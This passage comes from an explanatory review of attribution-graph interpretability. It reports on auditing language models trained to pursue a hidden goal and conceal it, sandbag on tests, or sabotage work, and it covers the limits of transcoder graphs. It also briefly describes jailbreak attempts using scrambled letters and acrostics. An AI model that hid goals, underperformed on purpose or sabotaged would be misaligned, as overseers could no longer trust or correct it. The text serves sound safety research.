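A feature can be active in every chat without affecting every reply. So the researchers traced three replies in which the model acted on a bias, then suppressed the bias features to see whether the behaviour went away:

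| Behaviour | Trained directly? | Normally | With bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a verse about the poem to a poem | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Mentions 9-1-1 after a list of law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Urges the user to vote after the same list | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Names the best one-word soup ingredient | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The figures for 9-1-1 and voting come from 50 sampled continuations of the same reply, starting just after the list of law schools. Nearly all continuations moved on to one of these two topics without the suppression, and almost none did with it.

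In the poem's graph, the bias features combine with features for poetry to activate groups of features involved in adding something to a text that seems finished. Two of these groups promote the words "And now", which open the extra verse. The law-school graph has a similar structure, but it has features for law instead of poetry, and its later features are for reporting emergencies and for voting.

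In the chocolate graph, by contrast, the bias features promote "Chocolate" only weakly, partly through features for baking ingredients. Most of the effect comes from features that are active on any recipe, such as those for herbs, which promote "chocolate" directly. The researchers infer that training also gave the model a fixed habit of mentioning chocolate, separate from its goal.

This matters for removing a hidden goal, because a habit could survive the removal of the goal that produced it. The habit alone isn't strong enough to produce "Chocolate" in this reply, since suppressing the bias features changed the answer. Direct training also doesn't always create such a habit. The researchers had trained the model to advise voting as well, and that advice disappeared completely when they suppressed the bias features.

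These results are good, but the researchers already knew the model's secret. They could recognise the bias feature because they knew which biases the invented documents described, and the transcoder had a feature for those biases partly because its training data included the documents. They could also choose to trace replies they knew showed the hidden behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether their method could find subtler goals that no document in the training data describes so directly.

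They also think the method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, so finding no problem would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Looking for the goal without knowing it

Marks and colleagues had already run a "blind auditing game", in which four teams tried to work out what was wrong with the model without being told its hidden goal. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that had the model's weights and samples of its training data all found the goal. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

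The successful teams could both look inside the model and search its training data, so their success doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped. The training data included documents that described the biases, and finding those documents would give an investigator most of the answer.

Auditors used at least two techniques that don't rely on the data. In one, they had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training had taught the model to keep the secret only when it wrote as the assistant, and Samuel Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user sometimes revealed everything. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, only 1.2% of samples in the original experiments revealed something about the biases. Another technique, having the model continue a third-person text about an assistant's strange behaviour, worked in 11.4% of samples.

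The other technique used sparse autoencoders, which showed features related to the hidden goal even on innocuous questions. Like the count of 100 chats, and unlike the graphs for the poem and the law schools, it didn't trace how the features affected a reply.

Attribution graphs have another disadvantage in a blind search, because the auditor first has to find a reply worth explaining. The odd verse and the sudden advice about 9-1-1 are easy to notice, and a graph can then help show that they have a common cause. If a model misbehaves rarely or subtly, finding such a reply may take most of the auditor's effort.

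### Later audits

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that plays the same game repeatedly, using chat, interpretability tools and searches of the training data. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may succeed less often on unfamiliar problems.

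Sheshadri and colleagues then rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Both persona tricks almost completely failed on the new version after its concealment training. A publicly available sparse autoencoder, trained on the ordinary Llama model, still had one feature that was active wherever the model acted on a bias, including when it quoted a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places or recommended a film. A sparse autoencoder can therefore have useful features even if it wasn't trained on the invented documents.

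But the same feature in the ordinary model responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry, so its label wouldn't reveal the goal. The researchers already knew what to look for when they selected it from the 20 most active features. They didn't run a blind game, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped anyone win one.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) make the most systematic comparison of tools. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, studied each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per attempt, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

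The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings of plain text for the target to continue. That tool needed no access to the target's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model. Some other internal tools helped on certain models, but steering the target towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%.

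Models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from example conversations. On the document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, the best tool reached 86.6%, and internal tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. The model that Marks and colleagues built also learned its biases from documents, so it may be easier to audit than its elaborate concealment suggests.

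Tools that produced good evidence on their own often failed to help the investigator. It used them too little, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or didn't reach a correct guess from the evidence. A graph with hundreds of nodes could easily cause the same problems.

Attribution graphs weren't among the 13 sets of tools in this comparison, but outsiders could now add them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also released versions of their models based on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3, and circuit-tracer supports public per-layer transcoders for that size. A test could give one group of investigators the graphs and a matched group everything but the graphs. Any benefit from the graphs should be easiest to see on the document-trained models.

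Other recent audits relied mainly on what models wrote and did. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team examined ten models for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. Sparse autoencoders and probes looked promising, but the researchers explored them only after the audit, when they knew which models were sandbagging.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor identified all five correctly within two hours, using about 2,100 conversations that an automated agent had generated. The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor found the other two by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. All three sabotaged fairly openly, and nobody had trained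 them to hide it, so this audit was easier than finding well-hidden sabotage would be.

Interpretability tends to get much better results in studies that plant a goal and then look for it. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports features whose strongest examples name the planted goal, including one about promoting a fictional brand of mousse. The researchers found these features by comparing transcripts in which the model pursued the goal with transcripts in which it didn't, but a real auditor wouldn't have transcripts sorted that way.

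Even in a blind game, researchers have planted the behaviour to be found. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results from such games can vary significantly with how researchers trained the model, and that it's unclear whether a tool that helps find implanted behaviour would also help find behaviour that arises naturally.

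## How much of the computation do the graphs leave unexplained?

An auditor who relied on attribution graphs would need to know how much they miss. Researchers can measure part of this by calculating how much of an output depends on the error nodes, which represent everything the transcoder failed to reproduce. Other gaps have no node, because the method holds attention fixed and leaves out inactive features.

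### Reconstruction error

The most direct measure compares the transcoder's estimate of each MLP output with the true output. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, define it for layer $\ell$ as

$$\text{FVU}^\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\|y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell\|^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|y^\ell - \bar{y}^\ell\|^2\right]}$$

where $\bar{y}^\ell$ is the layer's average output. FVU stands for "fraction of variance unexplained". A perfect transcoder scores 0, and one that always predicts the average scores 1.

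Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer research model and 21.7% for Haiku. The Haiku transcoder did worse even though it had more features (30 million against 10 million) and used more of them on each token (235 against 88). Haiku is more capable, so it presumably has more to represent.

The replacement model's next token matches the original's 50% of the time, but this figure also comes from the 18-layer model. It isn't a measurement of Haiku, whose transcoder leaves almost twice as much unexplained.

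An average over layers also hides large differences between them. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. When they allowed the same number of active features at every layer, the unexplained share was 5% to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. Researchers tend to find the most abstract features in the middle layers. If Haiku has the same pattern, its transcoder leaves the most unexplained in the layers that matter most for explaining how the model reasons.

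### Two scores for a graph

Reconstruction error counts all of a layer's output equally, but only some of it matters for a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore score each graph in two ways, both using the matrices from the pruning step. $M_{v,u}$ is the share of node $v$'s input that comes directly from node $u$, ignoring signs, and $B_{v,u}$ is the influence of $u$ on $v$ over all paths.

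The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that a reader can follow all the way back to the prompt. Every path traced backwards from the output $t$ ends at either a token or an error node, so the score adds up the part that ends at tokens:

$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{tokens}} B_{t,e}$$

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For the output and for each feature, let $f_v$ be the share of direct input that doesn't come from error nodes. The score is the average of these shares, weighted by how much each node influences the output:

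$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v w_v f_v}{\sum_v w_v}, \qquad w_t = 1,\quad w_v = B_{t,v}\ \text{for features}$$

Suppose an output takes 0.7 of its input from one feature and 0.3 from an error node. The feature takes 0.6 of its input from the prompt's tokens and 0.4 from another error node. The only path from the tokens to the output has a strength of 0.7 × 0.6, so the replacement score is 0.42. The remaining 0.58 starts at error nodes, with 0.3 reaching the output directly and 0.28 through the feature.

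For completeness, the output has a share of 0.7 and a weight of 1, and the feature has a share of 0.6 and a weight of 0.7:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.6}{1 + 0.7} = \frac{1.12}{1.7} \approx 0.66$$

Completeness is higher because it averages the losses at each step, while the replacement score compounds them. In a chain of five steps that each take 10% of their input from error nodes, completeness is 0.9 but the replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. So a graph can account for most of the input to each important node and still fail to trace much of the answer back to the prompt. This makes the replacement score more useful for finding which words in a prompt caused a refusal.

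### Scores for real graphs

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for a graph of the 18-layer model completing "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". With a CLT, the replacement score is 0.61 and completeness is 0.80. With per-layer transcoders, completeness is 0.78, but the replacement score falls to 0.37.

Path length seems to explain most of this difference. In graphs of a capital-city analogy prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If every step kept the share given by the completeness score, the replacement scores would be about 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for per-layer transcoders, close to the actual scores. This check is rough because the path lengths come from the analogy prompt and the scores from the telephone prompt. But it suggests that the CLT scores better mainly because its shorter paths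 give errors fewer places to enter, and the original model may not use those short paths.

One graph from a small model says little about graphs in general. Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the scores over 260 prompts, but they show those averages only in a chart, for the 18-layer model, and their text gives no scores for Haiku. Researchers working on open models have published more figures:

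| Model | Transcoder | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model, one prompt | cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 18-layer research model, one prompt | per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 1B | cross-layer | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, average of 100 prompts | cross-layer | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The GPT-2 and Llama figures come from Draye and colleagues, and the Qwen figures from Zhuo and colleagues. The two smaller models have better scores, but the teams used different transcoders and prompts, so this is only weak evidence that larger models are harder to explain.

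Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts where the model correctly predicted a next token that was rare, not too easy to guess, and absent from the earlier text. The last rule excludes cases like "Aunt Sally", in which the model copies an earlier word. The prompts also came from the same mix of text as the transcoder's training data. Safety researchers are usually more interested in wrong answers and unusual requests, where the scores are probably lower.

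A high score also doesn't prove that anyone understands the graph, because both scores count a feature as explained whether or not a person can say what it represents. For example, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds attribution graphs directly from a model's neurons. A graph that uses all of the neurons has a replacement score of 1.0 because it leaves no error, even though researchers turned to transcoders because neurons are often hard to interpret.

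It is fairer to compare graphs with similar numbers of active units. With 10 to 100 active units, transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope collection scored higher than a sparsified version of the model's own MLPs, but transcoders of another common type, called TopK, did not. These results, from 30 prompts, suggest that some transcoders add less than their scores imply.

### What pruning removes

Researchers usually read a pruned version of a graph, which explains less than the full one. According to the multi-lab review by Lindsey and colleagues, they score the pruned graph the same way as the full one, after moving each removed feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and token.

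Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph at four settings. The prompt asks the 18-layer model to finish the acronym for "The International Advanced Security Group":

| Share of influence kept when choosing nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The 27 most influential nodes give a completeness of 0.58, and adding another 209 raises it only to 0.87. Much of the computation therefore consists of many small contributions, and no setting makes the graph both small and nearly complete. At the default setting, about 30% of the weighted input to the nodes shown comes from nodes the graph omits.

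Researchers can also get a smaller graph by training the transcoder to use fewer features. The multi-lab review compared this with pruning on GPT-2 and found that a mixture works best. It recommends letting the transcoder use about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

The simplified diagrams in the Anthropic papers leave out still more, because they show only the groups of features that the researchers found most interesting. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams, explaining that they often omit dull but necessary parts, such as the features that detect that a prompt is a maths problem. Those omissions are a fair reason for a low score, but without any score, nobody knows how much of Haiku's computation the published diagrams cover.

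### A request in scrambled letters

Error nodes don't always leave a usable partial explanation. Ameisen and colleagues describe a jailbreak attempt that asks for an Office macro, a small program that runs inside a document, to find passwords and send them out. After the first few words, the request is written with jumbled letters and random capitals. The model still interprets the request correctly and refuses.

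The graph for the refused request with scrambled words has refusal features on the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace the refusal back to the words that caused it. The model must have decoded enough of the request to refuse, but the transcoder captured almost none of that decoding. In the acrostic jailbreak, by contrast, the words were ordinary, and the graph showed how Haiku picked out their first letters.

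The researchers didn't find this surprising, since the scrambled prompt is very different from typical text and the transcoder is likely to do badly on it. But people who write jailbreaks often use strange text on purpose, so the method may work worst on the inputs that a safety team most needs to understand. The multi-lab review also reports that in many cases there are too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important circuits.

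An auditor can at least tell when this has happened, because the scores are available for every graph. Ameisen and colleagues use them to flag prompts on which the method performs poorly. A low replacement score is a reason not to trust the graph, but it doesn't help explain the behaviour.

### What the error nodes contain

Ameisen and colleagues call the unexplained part "dark matter" and attribute it partly to transcoders that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. Larger transcoders would gradually solve the problem if missing features were its only cause.

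Sparse autoencoders also leave errors, and research on them suggests that making them larger would remove only part of the error. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict only about half of the error. They suggest that the predictable half contains features the autoencoder hasn't learned yet, while the other half consists largely of mistakes the autoencoder itself introduces.

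The same may be true of transcoders, though the proportions could differ. If the transcoder wrongly adds something to its estimate, the error node subtracts it. Some of the influence of error nodes would then come from steps in the model's reasoning that the transcoder missed, and some would only correct the transcoder's mistakes, but the graph doesn't show which is which.

Researchers have good reason not to treat the errors as harmless noise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes circuits built from sparse autoencoder features and error nodes. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupts the model. Attribution graphs put their error nodes on MLP outputs instead, so this result applies to them only indirectly.

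### Can better transcoders close the gap?

Making transcoders bigger reduces the unexplained variance only slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that it falls in proportion to the number of features raised to the power −0.16, so doubling the number of features reduces it by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving it would take about 76 times as many features. This is a long extrapolation, because they measured the trend only between 8,192 and 32,768 features per layer.

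Their own improvement changes how the transcoder divides its features among layers. A standard TopK transcoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest features at each layer. Theirs pools the features from all 36 layers and keeps the 360 strongest for each token, so difficult layers can use more. The middle layers gained features and the last layers lost them.

| Method on Qwen3-8B-Base | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score |
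|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 |
| Fixed number per layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 |
| One pool for all layers | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 |

The gains are small, with the unexplained share in layers 15 to 19 falling by 1.3 to 1.6 points from above 40%. The faster training may be more useful, because the fixed total let the researchers speed up each step by a factor of 2.9, which makes larger transcoders more practical to train. The table doesn't show that pooling would beat Anthropic's transcoders, because the JumpReLU version uses a different sparsity penalty from Anthropic's, and 41.2% of its features were inactive throughout a long stretch of training.

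JumpReLU reconstructed the MLP outputs least accurately of the three but had the second-highest replacement score, probably because its extra active features gave the graph more paths. A lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee a better graph.

The multi-lab review also found that skip transcoders, which add a plain linear connection from the MLP's input to its output, had a lower reconstruction error on GPT-2 than ordinary per-layer transcoders but generally no better replacement scores. The researchers think the extra connection passes on errors from earlier layers. On the larger Llama model, skip connections helped somewhat, though CLTs still did better.

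In the other case, the researchers trained a set of transcoders further to make the replacement model's predictions match GPT-2's more closely. This reduced the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20 but also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705, so matching a model's predictions more closely doesn't necessarily make its graphs more complete. Draye and colleagues found that training on the replacement score itself gave unstable and noisy results.

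### Why the model looked where it did

The replacement and completeness scores don't count the effect of frozen attention. A graph with a perfect score could still leave out the main step if that step was selecting which earlier words to use, as in the "Aunt Sally" example.

Multiple-choice questions are a more serious case, because the graph leaves out the reasoning itself. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865 labelled A, B and C. The model correctly chose B. In the graph, the answer comes mainly from a feature that is active on text following "(b)" and helps promote "B" as the output. The graph does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

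Investigating by hand, the researchers found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. The researchers suspect that the features mark the right option and cause the model to attend to it, but they say this involves significant conjecture and that other explanations are possible.

They found many other cases in which fixed attention makes the graphs "essentially useless". They mostly chose case studies where attention wasn't central, so the published examples probably make the method look more widely applicable than it is. Even in those examples, attention sometimes mattered a lot. In the acrostic jailbreak, switching off the "new sentence" features had opposite effects on the refusal depending on whether attention could change.

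In principle, researchers can explain attention with features too. An attention head gives each pair of positions a score, and the scores determine how much one position draws from another. If $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position doing the looking and $x_k$ is the one at the position it might look at, the score is roughly a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j \left(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\right)$$

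Here $W_{QK}$ is a matrix belonging to the head, $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is the vector it writes. For "Aunt Sally", a large positive term might pair a feature for "the current word is Aunt" with a feature for "the previous word was Aunt".

The drawback is the large number of feature pairs. With 235 active features at each position, one head comparing two positions would involve up to 55,225 pairs, and a model has many heads and many positions. Several heads may also perform one function together, so studying one head alone can be misleading.

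*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), published four months after the Haiku paper, introduced a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs. The paper presents the method as filling in a major missing piece of the team's earlier work. The OpenMOSS team has the same aim in its Qwen-3 graphs but uses trained replacements for the attention layers.

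*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) takes a narrower approach. It finds the parts of an attention head's internal space that carry particular features, then calculates how much each one contributes to the attention score and how much of the score remains unexplained. The unexplained part gives attention something like the error measure that MLP layers already have. The paper demonstrates the method on two known mechanisms, one that picks out items of a certain category and one that tracks which items in a text belong together.

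Another option is to train the model further so that its attention becomes sparse, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does with GPT-2. To account for 90% of the attribution, the altered model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer attention heads than the original. In one example, five heads were enough where the original used more than forty. The graphs are much easier to read, but they describe the altered model, so the method can't explain the behaviour of a model that a company has already released.

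Attention remains difficult even with these methods. Anthropic has described HeadVis, a tool for examining attention heads in Haiku and Gemma 3, on its Transformer Circuits Thread site. Anthropic notes that heads are harder to visualise than neurons, partly because they act across a whole text, and that a head's behaviour on a specific dataset can look quite different from its behaviour on text in general. Most outside researchers still treat attention as fixed. Draye and colleagues, for example, list attention as future work for their library.

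### Features that stay inactive

Frozen attention is a problem for only some prompts, but every graph omits the transcoder's inactive features, which are almost all of them. Usually these don't matter. Sometimes, though, a model's behavior depends on one feature keeping another inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan because other features suppress its "can't answer" features.

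The researchers found those features with a matched pair of prompts, and Ameisen and colleagues expect such pairs to be important in many later analyses. They also point out that researchers need a hypothesis about which inactive features matter before they can add them to a graph. This somewhat reduces one of the method's main benefits, the ability to explore without a hypothesis.

The constant weights between features might seem to offer a way out, because they exist whether or not a feature is active. But millions of these weights are interference, and the best filter that Ameisen and colleagues tried has a blind spot for inhibition. It multiplies the weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a measure of how often the two are active together:

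$$V_{ij}^{\text{filtered}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\, a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\; V_{ij}$$

If feature $i$ always prevents feature $j$ from becoming active, the two are never active together, so the product $a_j a_i$ and the filtered weight are always zero. The filter therefore removes the most effective inhibitory connections along with the interference.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching instead for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. A researcher would switch off each active feature in turn and record which inactive ones became active. In Haiku, a 20-token prompt with about 235 active features per token would take about 4,700 runs, which is feasible for one prompt. But the search would miss any feature that stays inactive unless several others are switched off at once. The "can't answer" features might be an example, since two separate groups of features inhibit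 them on the Jordan question.

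## Do the traced circuits match what the model does?

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, which might reach the same outputs as the original model by different steps. The graph could therefore be wrong about the original even if the transcoder left no error and researchers could also trace attention and inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the degree to which the two models' steps agree.

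A transcoder stands in for one of the model's computations, so it can get the right result by a different method from the model's. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the attribution graph papers on Claude 3.5 Haiku, compares this to sorting a list, which many algorithms can do with identical results. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) explains that sparse autoencoders largely avoid the problem because they only describe what a model's activations contain.

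The transcoder is trained to reproduce the output of every MLP layer, not only the final answer, which limits how far its method can diverge from the model's. Similarly, a sorting program that had to match another program's memory after every step would probably have to use the same algorithm. But the transcoder's method can still differ from the model's within a single layer.

### One memorised input

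Olah's example is a one-layer network that returns the absolute value of each number in its input. It uses two neurons per number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it found this solution. He then made 5% of the training data a single repeated input, $p$ = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …], and the transcoder developed a feature for that input:

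$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

This feature lowers the sparsity penalty by letting the transcoder handle $p$ with one active feature instead of three. The original network doesn't treat $p$ specially, so the transcoder has memorised something that the network didn't.

The output on $p$ is the same either way, but the difference appears when the input changes. For example, suppose we set λ = 1 and b = 2 and lower the first number in $p$ from 1 to 0.5. The original network then gives 0.5, 1 and 1 for the first three numbers. The memorised feature alone gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, because it treats the three numbers as a unit.

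*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that matching outputs is a test of behaviour, so it can't distinguish two mechanisms that behave identically in every test. This is why researchers test a graph by perturbing the original model.

Olah also tried a remedy called Jacobian matching, which penalises the transcoder when its output responds to small changes in the input differently from the original layer's output. This removed the memorised feature but left some other features slightly off. He asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary experiments, and he doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model, where superposition blurs the responses.

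### How similarly the two models respond

Ameisen and colleagues measured faithfulness in several ways. In one experiment, they switched off each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how much the activity of later features changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.72.

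The 0.72 shows that the graph is fairly good at ranking which features matter to which. It does not show whether the graph correctly separates excitation from inhibition, because the researchers used the absolute size of each change to match their influence score, which ignores signs.

A broader experiment compared the whole local replacement model with the original. The researchers made the same perturbation in both, at a single token, and recorded how the activity at each later layer changed. Call the change in the original $\Delta$ and the change in the replacement $\hat{\Delta}$. They compared the two with a cosine similarity and a normalised error:

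$$\cos = \frac{\Delta \cdot \hat{\Delta}}{\|\Delta\|\,\|\hat{\Delta}\|} \qquad \text{error} = \frac{\|\hat{\Delta} - \Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the two changes point in the same direction, and 0 means that their directions are unrelated. One layer after the perturbation, the cosine was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. When the cosine is 0.8, the error can't be lower than 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, however well the sizes match, so most of the error at this layer comes from the difference in direction.

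After a perturbation, the local replacement model and the original model disagree more with each successive layer. The predicted direction of the change gets worse gradually, but the predicted size can be badly wrong, and larger cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) predict size less accurately than smaller ones. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation is the cause. The original model rescales its activity after a perturbation, while the local replacement model keeps the scaling factors from the unperturbed run.

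Per-layer transcoders have the same weakness. Their cosine scores were broadly similar. Their error was lower one layer after the perturbation but grew slightly faster over several layers in the largest versions.

Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their method predicts effects reasonably well a few layers away and much worse many layers away. A claim that one feature activates another a few layers later is therefore more reliable than a claim about a long chain, such as the one from "bleach" to a refusal. They made this layer-by-layer comparison on the 18-layer research model, so the evidence for Haiku has to come from interventions on each case.

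### Which intervention results count as evidence

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so researchers can't intervene on it by simply adding its vector at every layer while the model runs. The change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3, and adding the vector again at layer 3 would count that part twice.

Their solution, constrained patching, is the procedure from the Dallas experiment. It holds the MLP outputs at their altered values through a chosen range of layers. Suppose the altered feature is in layer 1 and the range ends at layer 5. A feature in layer 3 will respond to the change, but its effects on the MLPs at layers 4 and 5 will be partly or completely lost, because the patch overwrites those MLPs' outputs.

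A drawback of this solution is that part of every experiment can hardly fail. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another within the range is nearly the same linear sum that the graph used to calculate the edge between them. Ameisen and colleagues say that these direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that confirmation is guaranteed when the range ends at the layer where the second feature reads its input.

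Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the probability of a word. If researchers suppress A, B's activity falls automatically, so the real test is whether C and the word's probability change as the graph predicts. In the Dallas experiment, for example, the Texas features were almost bound to weaken when the researchers inhibited "Dallas", but nothing in the procedure forced Haiku to name a different state's capital. Some of the 0.72 correlation must also be automatic, because the researchers patched each feature over a range that included the next two layers.

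Changes in the model's final output are stronger evidence because the original model produces them through its actual mechanism. They are most convincing when the altered feature is several steps from the output and the graph predicts a specific new answer. For example, replacing Texas with California and getting "Sacramento" shows much more than raising a "say Austin" feature and getting "Austin", which shows very little.

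The results for the sum 36 + 59 match the graph less closely. Haiku's graph shows one path that works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and others that estimate the rough size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph predicts, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they reversed the features for the final 9, Haiku answered 91, where the same reasoning, using 6 + 6, would give 92. The graph correctly predicted which digit would change, but was less reliable for predicting the new digit.

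The need for very strong interventions weakens this evidence. To change Haiku's answers, researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values, and features they added often had to be much more active than usual. Ameisen and colleagues think they have to overcompensate because their features capture only part of each mechanism. For example, if a signal has a strength of 3 and the transcoder's features carry only 1 of it, setting them to zero leaves 2. To cancel the signal, researchers have to set the features to minus two times their normal value.

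That is plausible, but an intervention that strong could also produce the same word through a route the model doesn't normally use. In Che and Li's tests on Gemma, the "unknown entity" feature caused many refusals under strong steering but had almost no effect at its natural values. A large intervention shows that features can change an output, but it's a poor measure of how much they normally affect it.

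### A CLT that skips a step

The structure of a CLT also creates a risk that the traced circuits won't match what the model does. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed by the ICML machine learning conference, demonstrates this in a toy model whose steps are known because the researchers set its weights by hand.

The model has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either +1 or −1. It has to report whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer compares the members of each pair, and the second layer combines the results:

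$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

Each pair that differs contributes 1 to the sum, so $i$ is 1 only when both pairs differ. The second layer depends entirely on what the first layer computed.

Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps. The CLT reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table instead. For example, $a - b + c - d$ equals 4 for only one combination of inputs and is at most 2 for all others, so a single feature with a suitable threshold can detect that combination. Four such features cover every case where the answer is yes, and each can write directly to the second layer's output.

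A graph made with this CLT would show two parallel one-step paths, one from the inputs to the comparisons and one from the inputs to the answer. It would show no connection between the comparisons and the answer, even though cutting that connection in the real model destroys the answer.

The sparsity penalty encourages the CLT to drop the intermediate step. The penalty for each active feature depends on the combined length of the vectors it writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four features that each write one such vector to a single layer have a total length of 4. The tanh function further reduces the penalty for the extra vectors. Once a feature is active, writing to another layer adds very little to the penalty, but activating a new feature in that layer adds nearly the full penalty for a feature. Nothing in the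 training objective rewards the CLT for keeping the intermediate step.

This failure is limited because a lookup table needs a feature for every combination it covers, which is practical with 16 possible inputs but not for most of language. The toy model shows that the failure can happen and why training favours it, but not how common it is in real models.

The paper calls its evidence from real language models preliminary. In GPT-2 small, the CLT had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers, while matched per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the output came from the first two layers, while the contribution from per-layer transcoders built up steadily with depth.

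The two kinds of graph also differ on how Gemma completes a well-known software licence, where "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" is followed by "sell". The per-layer graph has general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which combine with features for words about selling. The CLT graph goes almost directly from the words of the licence to the answer, as if Gemma had memorised it.

Steering experiments support the per-layer version. When the researchers suppressed the verb features, Gemma preferred "selling" to "sell", and the same features changed the form of the verb in an invented licence. So Gemma can use a general representation of verb form that the CLT graph omits. The CLT graph may still be right about the real licence, because nobody knows the true mechanism, and the per-layer transcoders may have added steps that Gemma doesn't need there.

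### Copenhagen and Denmark

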